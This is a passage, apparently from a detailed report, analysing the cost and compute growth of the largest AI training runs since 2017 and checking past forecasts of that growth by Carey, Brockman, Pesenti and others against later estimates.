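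The estimates for individual runs are rough. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval for amortized costs of about a factor of three or four either way on GPUs, and a factor of five on TPUs. They could check only two runs against reported costs. For OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, the training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, above both their rental estimate of $1.5 million and their amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a grant-funded language model, the reported costs imply about $1.2 million, between their rental and amortized estimates.

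### The cost of the largest runs from 2017 to 2026

The three prices grew at nearly the same rate, though their levels differ greatly. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Measured by rental or purchase price, it grew 2.5 times a year. Without the models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, amortized cost grew 3.0 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, cost rises tenfold in 2.6 years, whereas on Carey's premises the 3.4-month trend would have required a tenfold rise every 13 to 15 months.

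The table lists the costs of some of the largest runs. A dash means there is no estimate, and several entries are calculations explained below.

| Run | Date | Amortized hardware and electricity | Renting the chips | Buying the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | $0.6 million | $9–35 million | up to $35 million |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | – | about $3 million | – |
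| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about $2 million | about $5 million | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | – | $800 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | about $390 million | $2–5 billion |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | $490 million | nearly $10 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $450–750 million | – | about $5.5 billion |

AlphaStar's twelve agents used a total of 405,000 TPU-hours, or $2.6 million at $6.50 an hour. Even the inputs behind the highest estimate of its compute give a cost of only $21 million. For GPT-3, Lohn and Musser's rate of $450 per petaflop/s-day applies to chips running at full speed. If the chips reach a third of that speed, the rate triples and GPT-3 costs $4.9 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate $4 million in amortized hardware for the whole GPT-3 project. If the experiments took their usual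 share, the final run accounted for just under $2 million of that.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost less to train than GPT-4, although it used more than twice as much compute. Cottier and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that Google makes its own chips and so avoids Nvidia's markup. Their method also counts Google's chips as having lost more than half their value between when they were announced and when Gemini was trained, which makes training on older chips look cheaper.

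Grok 4 is the best-documented run of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, this comes to $490 million, and the other method, depreciation plus electricity, gives the same figure. Both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is little evidence that the estimate is right. The purchase price in the table is Epoch AI's figure for the second phase of Colossus, the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, and the run may not have used all of that phase.

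Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with every input at its low end and $1.2 billion with every input at its high end.

No price seems to have been published for any single training run of 2026. The cost of GPT-6 Astra can be roughly estimated from the 100,000 or more Blackwell chips that OpenAI used. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the economics of training, prices a rack of 72 such chips at about $4 million with everything included. That is $55,000 a chip, or about $5.5 billion for 100,000. A run of three to five months would use up 8 to 13 per cent of their value, or $450 million to $750 million before electricity. A second estimate starts from the cost of Grok 4 and doubles the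 compute. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, and adjusting for this gives about $600 million for Astra. Both figures depend on the unconfirmed estimate that Astra used nearly 10^27 operations.

These prices are consistent with the longer trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month and finds that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend, extended from GPT-4, gives about $310 million for July 2025, somewhat less than the estimate for Grok 4, and $860 million for September 2026, somewhat more than the estimates for Astra.

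### Which causes fit the date

Carey put the most a company could spend on a training run at $20 billion, which is 570 to 2,000 times his estimate of $10 million to $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. For some years after AlphaGo Zero, the largest runs did not get much more expensive. AlphaStar and GPT-3 cost less than AlphaGo Zero at rental prices, and GPT-3 cost only about three times as much by amortized cost. Staying on the trend would have multiplied the cost by 100 to 290 over the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. The largest run used at most about 0.2 per cent of Google's research budget, so the size of that whole budget cannot have been the constraint.

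A more realistic ceiling is lower, because no company spends its entire research budget on one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and GPT-4.5's final run would have been about 8 per cent of that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that final runs account for a minority of research compute, based on accounts that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published before their stock-market listings. If Carey's company also stopped at 8 per cent, its ceiling would be $1.6 billion, still 45 to 160 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and the trend could have continued until sometime between mid-2019 and mid-2020. A much tighter limit inside DeepMind could have applied earlier, but outsiders do not know what DeepMind was allowed to spend.

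The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 came too late to have started the slowdown, because Epoch AI's interval for the date of the break ends in August 2019. The shortage also doesn't seem to have held back the largest runs much, since GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, each among the largest models yet trained, all appeared during those years. It may have delayed some runs, but there is no second break in the data that would show it.

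In principle, undisclosed models are a better explanation for the slowdown. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold details such as parameter counts. But this secrecy grew after the break, during years in which the estimates show steady growth. It could explain the slowdown only if companies had started hiding their largest runs in early 2018. By May 2020, the trend required a run 25 times the size of GPT-3's. Such a run would have cost about $125 million at GPT-3's rental price, and no product or later disclosure has pointed to one.

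The difficulty of building large clusters fits the date of the slowdown better. Epoch AI suggests that runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Leaving out the Go programs, the record stood at almost exactly that level from 2018 until late 2019. The explanation is plausible for the P100, a common Nvidia GPU of 2016, because 10^22 operations would take about 550 of them running for a month at a third of their rated speed. But Nvidia's next chip, the V100, was more than six times faster at the low-precision arithmetic that training uses, so fewer than 90 would have been enough. By the same calculation, GPT-3 needed about 2,700 V100s for a month. Google had already run several thousand TPUs at once for AlphaGo Zero, but training one network across thousands of chips is harder than having them play separate games, so engineering could have delayed developers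 by a year or two. It explains less convincingly why nobody outside Go tried a run ten times larger in 2018.

Epoch AI suggests that the clusters are only part of the explanation. It proposes that between 2010 and 2018 there was a "compute overhang", meaning that researchers' experiments were small compared with the compute they could have used. The growth up to 2018 would then have been partly a one-off catch-up, as Hernandez's account of the years after 2012 also implies, and further growth would have had to wait for new clusters once the spare capacity ran out. Epoch AI says it lacks the information to determine what caused the slowdown and is not confident in this account.

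Hernandez's figures imply that over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, spending grew about 8-fold a year and the compute a dollar bought grew about 1.5-fold. Since 2018, chip-hours in the largest runs have grown about 2.6-fold a year and chip speed about 1.4-fold. Hardware kept improving at nearly the same pace, so almost all of the slowdown came from developers adding chip-hours more slowly. One would expect this at the end of an overhang, but also if developers had simply become less willing to spend.

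Weak expected returns are the other explanation that fits. A company that could afford a $100 million run in 2018 would still have wanted some reason to think the result would be worth the money. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a very large run could master a board game, but that was not a product. Cottier and colleagues attribute the growth in costs partly to the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its size and data grow. Researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, published an influential set of these laws in 2020, the year of GPT-3. Developers could use them to estimate from small runs how much better a large one would be. The timing fits the recovery of the record from 2020 onwards, but scaling laws do less to explain why growth stopped in 2018, and nobody recorded what companies expected to earn from larger runs at the time.

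The end of the overhang, combined with weak expected returns, seems the most likely cause of the slowdown, and neither requires a company to have run out of money. Cost still matters in this explanation, because a run that costs seven times as much as last year's needs much more justification than a small run. But the evidence rules out the mechanism in Carey's calculation, in which spending rises until it reaches the most that anyone can pay.

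### Where the growth has come from since 2018

Epoch AI split the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018 into three factors and fitted a separate trend to each. The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Factor | Growth a year | Interval | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
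| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its growth rate. Their product grows 3.6 times a year, less than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2 times for training compute. The estimates differ because papers leave out different details, so each trend covers a somewhat different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3 times a year. Developers may also have got better at keeping their chips busy, by about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models have data on this.

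The shares depend a little on the choice of models and period. Among the five largest models at each date, rather than the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth. If the period starts in 2017, chip speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.4.

More chips and longer runs together increased chip-hours 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold yearly growth in cost. An hour on a frontier chip has therefore cost developers about the same each year, while the chip has done more computation in that hour. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year and cost grew 2.4-fold, which implies that a dollar bought about 1.75 times as much compute each year. That is faster than the 1.38-fold yearly improvement that Cottier and colleagues assumed when they depreciated the hardware. They note that their rate leaves out one-off gains from lower-precision arithmetic, which probably explain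 part of the difference. The two growth rates also cover different years.

Spending seems to have grown faster in recent years. Epoch AI now reports that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the compute that spending buys would grow 5.2-fold a year, almost the same as the fivefold growth Epoch measures. On this evidence, nearly four fifths of the recent growth in compute comes from higher spending.

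### Carey's calculation at the observed rate

Carey's formula works with any growth rate, including the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues measured. At that rate, a cost that starts at $10 million reaches $20 billion after ln(2,000) / ln(2.4) ≈ 8.7 years and the government's $200 billion after 11.3 years. The table also gives results for other growth rates and starting prices.

| Starting price | Growth a year | Years to $20 billion | Years to $200 billion |
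|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, October 2017 | 2.4 times | 8.7 (June 2026) | 11.3 (early 2029) |
| $10 million, October 2017 | 2.0 times | 11.0 (autumn 2028) | 14.3 (early 2032) |
| $10 million, October 2017 | 2.9 times | 7.1 (end of 2024) | 9.3 (early 2027) |
| $0.6 million, October 2017 | 2.4 times | 11.9 (autumn 2029) | 14.5 (spring 2032) |
| $490 million, July 2025 | 2.4 times | 4.2 (autumn 2029) | 6.9 (mid-2032) |
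| $490 million, July 2025 | 3.5 times | 3.0 (mid-2028) | 4.8 (spring 2030) |

This calculation is not a forecast. It assumes that costs grow at a constant rate and that the ceilings stay where Carey put them in 2018, and neither assumption has much support. The first row puts a $20 billion run in June 2026, when the largest run with a cost estimate had cost about $0.5 billion. The line from Carey's starting price of $10 million reaches $8.8 billion by July 2025, which is 18 times Grok 4's amortized cost. That starting price was 17 times the amortized cost of AlphaGo Zero, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from mixing two kinds of price. A line that starts from AlphaGo Zero's $0.6 million and grows 2.4 times a year reaches $530 million by July 2025. This is close to Grok 4's $490 million partly by luck, since the AlphaGo Zero figure could be wrong by a factor of five.

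Costs look very different when measured by purchase price. *Slowdown After 2028* put the cost of the training system that OpenAI's partners were building at Abilene, Texas, for 2026 at $22 billion to $28 billion, up from $4 billion to $5 billion for the largest systems of 2024. That one system would already exceed Carey's ceiling for a company in 2026, but the ceiling was for a single training run, and the system will train many models.

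### Lead times and a later slowdown

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth would slow because of longer lead times, rather than a spending ceiling. Lead time is the time between planning a project and putting the finished model to use. It gets longer as the hardware gets more expensive, because the developer has to wait for different things. They estimated the delay at each level of investment.

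| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | about zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | about half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | 4–5 years |

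Lead times matter because nobody knows what a much larger system will earn. An investor could in principle pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but would lose almost everything if the returns disappointed. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time, waiting after each step to see what the deployed models earn. The growth rate then depends on how long each step takes. A tenfold step every two years is growth of 3.2 times a year, every three years 2.2 times, and every five years 1.6 times.

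Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion and had been growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. With the longer lead times, they put the date at about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move it only to about 2032, and the rest of the delay presumably comes from delays accumulating from one step to the next. The one-year estimate is also uncertain, since elsewhere in the article they use eight months as their central figure and consider four plausible.

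Their table, applied to 2018, gives another reason why the 3.4-month trend could not have lasted. DeepMind's hardware cost up to $35 million in 2017. If the purchase price had grown six- to ninefold a year, as Carey's premises imply, it would have reached $1.3 billion to $2.8 billion by October 2019 and $8 billion to $25 billion by October 2020. Someone would have had to start building the site for the 2020 run in 2018 or early 2019, before the results of the previous runs were in. Lead times would probably have ended the trend in 2019 or 2020 even with unlimited money. They do not explain the actual break, because the largest runs at that point were at or near a scale that a developer could rent.

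The slowdown that Edelman and Ho predict would reach training runs late. A laboratory can keep enlarging its biggest run for a while by giving it a greater share of its total compute, and they thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years. Builders have also beaten the usual schedules. xAI finished the first Colossus site in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. For gigawatt-scale sites, Epoch AI now puts the build time at about 2.1 years, within the range that Edelman and Ho assumed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead of the revenue.

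Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for developers. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). About two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. At that share, its research compute now costs around $26 billion a year, more than the research budget that Carey took as a company's ceiling. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion more on compute (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), though Tom's Hardware's own tally of the contracts comes to about $800 billion.

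*Slowdown After 2028* argues that money will again limit the growth of training compute, but at a much higher level of spending. It estimates that the purchase price of the largest training system grows about 2.35 times a year, reaching $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It describes the first figure as borderline plausible and the second as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which the essay puts at 1.4 times a year. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the roughly 2,000-fold growth in training systems that the essay expects between 2022 and 2028.

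A commenter on the essay thought this overstated the slowdown, because chip-makers' profit margins would probably shrink once demand stopped rising so fast, and factories would keep making more chips each year. The commenter estimated growth of about 1.56 times a year, so the same 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. The essay's writer replied that lower margins would cut the cost of a system by 60 per cent at most, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

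## Other forecasts of the trend, and how they came out

Several people besides Carey made public forecasts between 2018 and 2022 about how long the 3.4-month trend would last, what a training run could cost or how large particular runs would be. Enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts.

### Brockman's five more years

Greg Brockman made the boldest forecast, in testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 26 June 2018, two weeks before Carey's post. He said that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, and that OpenAI expected this to "continue for the next five years" on proven hardware, without breakthroughs such as quantum computing. If a phone battery that lasts a day had improved as much as training compute had since 2012, he said, it would last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100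 million years (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). That is a further 125,000-fold increase, close to the 145,000-fold increase that doubling every 3.5 months would give over five years.

By June 2023 the largest known run was GPT-4, which used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Even if the five years start on the day of the hearing, with AlphaGo Zero as the starting point, the forecast was about 1,000 times too high. It would still be about 30 times too high if GPT-4 used the most compute that Epoch AI's margin of error allows.

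Brockman was more careful in the written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but he gave no date. He gave the five-year period for a weaker claim, that current methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year". That claim has held up, as the training compute of frontier models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018.

Brockman based his forecast on hardware. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI computers, and he expected researchers to learn to use many such machines at once. The record training runs of the next five years instead used chips from Nvidia and Google, which already supplied the field.

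He did not mention the cost of the runs in his opening statement or his written testimony. The amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.75-fold a year since 2018, or 16-fold over five years. To reach 125,000-fold growth, developers would have had to multiply their spending on the largest run by about 7,600. If AlphaGo Zero cost $0.6 million, the lowest estimate, a single run in 2023 would have cost $4.6 billion. Starting from Carey's $10 million, it would have cost $76 billion.

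### Pesenti's limit on cost

In July 2019 Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, told a conference that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. He expected their use of compute to keep growing, but more slowly, because nobody could keep up with growth of "10 times a year", according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019). Growth has been slower, as he expected, at about fivefold a year since 2020, but companies were not near their limit. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used about 6,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was probably still the largest run when he spoke.

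He gave a figure for the limit in a December 2019 interview with *Wired*. *Facebook VP*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes him as saying that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year and had reached perhaps seven figures, but would not reach "nine or 10 figures" (at least $100 million) because nobody could afford it.

His limit held for about five years. GPT-4's final run had an amortized cost of about $40 million in 2022, but GPT-4.5 probably passed $100 million in early 2025, and Grok 4 cost about $490 million that July. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events, also predict the price of the most expensive run each year. One year in Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* has resolved at $178 million. No single run is known to have cost $1 billion, although the hardware for the largest ones has cost several billion dollars.

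Pesenti was wrong about the limit on costs, and also wrong that they were rising tenfold a year in 2019. AlphaStar, announced that January, cost about $3 million at rental prices, less than AlphaGo Zero had cost two years earlier. At tenfold a year, the cost of a training run would have risen from seven figures to nine by about 2021, and a company that expected such a bill might well have refused to pay it. Because costs grew only about 2.4-fold a year, developers had more time to see what each model could do and earn before paying for the next.

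Pesenti's claim that "nobody can afford that" was also not literally true in 2019. A $100 million run would have cost 0.6 per cent of the $16.6 billion that Carey gave as Google's research budget. Pesenti was presumably judging what a research experiment was worth to a company like his, and that judgement changed once language models became products.

### Costs projected from benchmark scores

Brockman and Pesenti talked about growth over time, while Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) asked in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* how much compute a given improvement in accuracy requires. They collected 1,058 research papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text.

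Their theoretical argument starts from the premise that modern neural networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it grows at least as the square of the data. According to statistical theory, error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. In general, compute has to grow at least as the fourth power of performance, measured as the inverse of the error.

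The published results were much worse than this lower bound. On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, compute grew as the ninth power of performance (95 per cent interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error takes 512 times the compute. Compute explained 43 per cent of the variation in the scores. When Thompson and colleagues estimated compute from the hardware and training time instead, the power for ImageNet rose to about 14. For object detection, translation and named-entity recognition it was around 50.

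They then projected what better scores would cost at the prices of the time. The best ImageNet system got 11.5 per cent of images wrong, and they estimated that training it took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million. An error rate of 5 per cent would take 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that deep learning could not reach such scores with the methods then in use and that the limits of compute would "soon" constrain it.

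These dollar figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. The $100 billion estimate assumes a fourteenth-power curve. With a ninth-power curve, reducing the error from 11.5 to 5 per cent would take 1,800 times the compute instead of 100,000 times, and cost about $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law and gave a cost of $10^19, far more than the world produces in a year. Progress by compute alone is expensive under all these estimates, but they differ too much to predict when the cost will stop anyone.

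Developers have since come within about a factor of ten of the 10^28 FLOP that Thompson and colleagues projected and thought prohibitive, judging by GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. At the price implied by Grok 4's estimated cost, about $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP, 10^28 FLOP would now cost about $10 billion. But the largest runs have trained language models rather than image classifiers, so nobody has tested whether that much compute would bring the ImageNet error down to 5 per cent.

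Thompson and colleagues also measured how far better algorithms could substitute for more compute. When they added a time trend to the ImageNet regression, three years of better algorithms were worth as much as ten times the compute. They doubted that this applied to the most advanced systems, and thought that finding better algorithms might itself take more compute.

### A projection of a trend that had already broken

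In a January 2022 policy paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month trend at constant prices. They projected that the cost of the largest training run would rise from more than $450 million at the end of 2021 to pass the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022. It would then pass the $13 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, the annual cost of the Apollo programme (scaled to today's economy) in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026. They based their forecast on these dates, concluding that the trend had two to three years left at most.

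The arithmetic is sound, and falling prices hardly change the dates. The projection shows that compute could not have kept doubling every 3.4 months through the 2020s on any reasonable assumption about budgets. It cannot show when the trend would end, because a trend can break long before it becomes unaffordable, and this one had broken four years earlier. It also cannot show why the trend ended or how fast compute would grow afterwards.

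Lohn and Musser's own figures contained evidence of the earlier break. Their trend line predicted a run of 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, but GPT-3 used 3,640. Microsoft and Nvidia had not said how long they trained Megatron-Turing NLG, so Lohn and Musser used an estimate for a larger planned model, 42,000 petaflop/s-days, instead. Even that would have been a year behind the line in October 2021. The later estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG itself, about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, puts it about 20 months behind.

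Their other method came much closer. In 2020 OpenAI published equations for the least compute needed to train a language model of a given size. Lohn and Musser applied them to a hypothetical GPT-4 a hundred times larger than GPT-3, and got at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year. The real GPT-4 used about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, on 25,000 GPUs running for about three months, which is equivalent to some 6,000 running for a year. Extending the 3.4-month trend to March 2023 would have given about 20 million petaflop/s-days for the largest run, some 80 times more than GPT-4 used. Lohn and Musser's estimate was close partly by luck, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how large the real model would be.

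Lohn and Musser's least successful conclusions were about the years ahead. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. They therefore advised governments to prioritise talent over spending on computing power. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes code. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the compute used in the largest training run has grown about 3,200-fold since GPT-3.

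They also thought coordinating thousands of chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG was so big that it had to be spread over 280 GPUs, and its developers trained several copies at once on different data, using 4,480 GPUs in total. Some experts doubted that developers could go much further with models like GPT-3. OpenAI used more than five times as many GPUs for GPT-4 as Megatron-Turing NLG's developers had, and more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

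### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms ask precise questions and record the answers, which makes their forecasts easier to check. On 17 January 2019, Metaculus opened *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, a question about whether a training run would reach that number, about 6 × 10^23, by the end of the year. Its 68 forecasters gave this a 70 per cent chance, but the answer was no. No run is known to have reached that level until the autumn of 2021.

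A firm believer in the trend would have given a higher chance than the forecasters' 70 per cent. A line that doubles every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero had passed 6 × 10^23 by the spring of 2018, and the lower line fitted through all of OpenAI's systems would have passed it in about May 2019. The early estimate for AlphaStar, announced a week after the question opened, would also have settled it as a yes. One miss is little evidence of the forecasters' skill, because events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten.

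A longer series, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021), opened in January 2021 and covers several dates. Three of them have resolved, one on Metaculus at 13,500 petaflop/s-days and two more at 31,700 and 321,000. The 3.4-month trend would have overestimated all three. It had passed the highest result before the question opened, by the end of 2019 if extended from AlphaGo Zero and by the end of 2020 if the fitted line is used.

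Some users came close when they forecast a particular model. In January 2022 the user Tamay posted the question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022), before OpenAI had announced the model. The 43 forecasters' combined answer was 1.3 × 10^25, and the question resolved at 2.1 × 10^25, 1.6 times higher. But forecasting stayed open until well after GPT-4 came out, so the final answer may include guesses people made after reading reports about the hardware. The resolution figure also comes from Epoch AI rather than OpenAI, and its margin of error is far wider than the gap between the two numbers.

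At least one forecast of cost was too low. In the XPT, a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median answer from superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, was $35 million. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. GPT-4 had finished training that August at an amortized cost of about $40 million, and renting the chips would have cost more. The forecast was therefore probably out of date before it was final, although nobody outside OpenAI could have known.

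A forecast can also go untested because of how its question is worded. In February 2024 the 32 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) gave a 90 per cent chance that the government would find, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required companies to report such runs. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP the following month.

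The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* concerns a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. RAND will judge the outcome from what developers disclose or, if that is not available, from Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-6 Astra is estimated at nearly 10^27 FLOP, so a small revision to that estimate could decide the result.

### The old figure in later work

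Many writers treated OpenAI's growth rate as current after its data ended in December 2017. VentureBeat reported that Pesenti, at the July 2019 conference, cited OpenAI for tenfold annual growth since 2012. A year later, Thompson and colleagues cited the same post for growth of about tenfold a year "from 2012 to 2019", a period that runs two years past the end of the data.

Lohn and Musser went further in 2022, writing that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". They also reported that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which does not fit that claim. Over the 92 months between the two systems, that increase is a doubling every 4.8 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have given an increase of about 140 million-fold.

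By late 2022, other papers were using the estimates from larger datasets. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (October 2022) draws on Sevilla and colleagues for a doubling time of about six months, but it applies that pace only to 2010 to 2015, and they had found it for the whole period to 2022. It also repeats the 600,000-fold figure as a description of current models, although Google had published PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3, six months earlier.

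Lohn had revised his position by 2023, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes growth as slower in the early 2020s than in the 2010s. In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute of leading systems had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years, which works out to a doubling every 5.5 months.

### How the errors compare

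The table sets the main forecasts against what happened.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | June 2018 | Compute of the largest run grows 125,000-fold in five years | About 130-fold |
| Carey | July 2018 | Cost ends the trend within 3.5 to 10 years | The trend had ended around January 2018 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2019 | 70% chance of a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2019 | None until autumn 2021 |
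| Pesenti, in VentureBeat | July 2019 | Growth slower than tenfold a year | About fivefold a year since 2020 |
| Pesenti, in Becker's Hospital Review | December 2019 | No run will cost $100 million | Exceeded by 2025 |
| Thompson and colleagues | 2020 | 10^28 FLOP is prohibitively expensive | Largest run is about a tenth of that |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | The trend breaks within two to three years at the latest | It had already broken |

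Extending the trend line produced by far the largest error. Brockman's forecast implies growth of about 10.5 times a year, 2.5 times the rate of frontier models since 2018. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 100. The remaining factor of ten in the error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than the typical large run of its time.

Pesenti's ceiling was wrong by much less. His limit held for about five years, but training Grok 4 cost about five times the $100 million he thought impossible. The error keeps growing because the ceiling is fixed and the cost of frontier training now rises about 3.5-fold a year.

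Carey was right that the trend could not last, as were Lohn and Musser, but they estimated only the longest it could continue, so any earlier end would have fit their calculations. They did not predict the growth rate that would follow. Someone who took the end of the 3.4-month trend to mean that compute would soon stop growing quickly would have greatly underestimated later growth, the opposite of Brockman's error.
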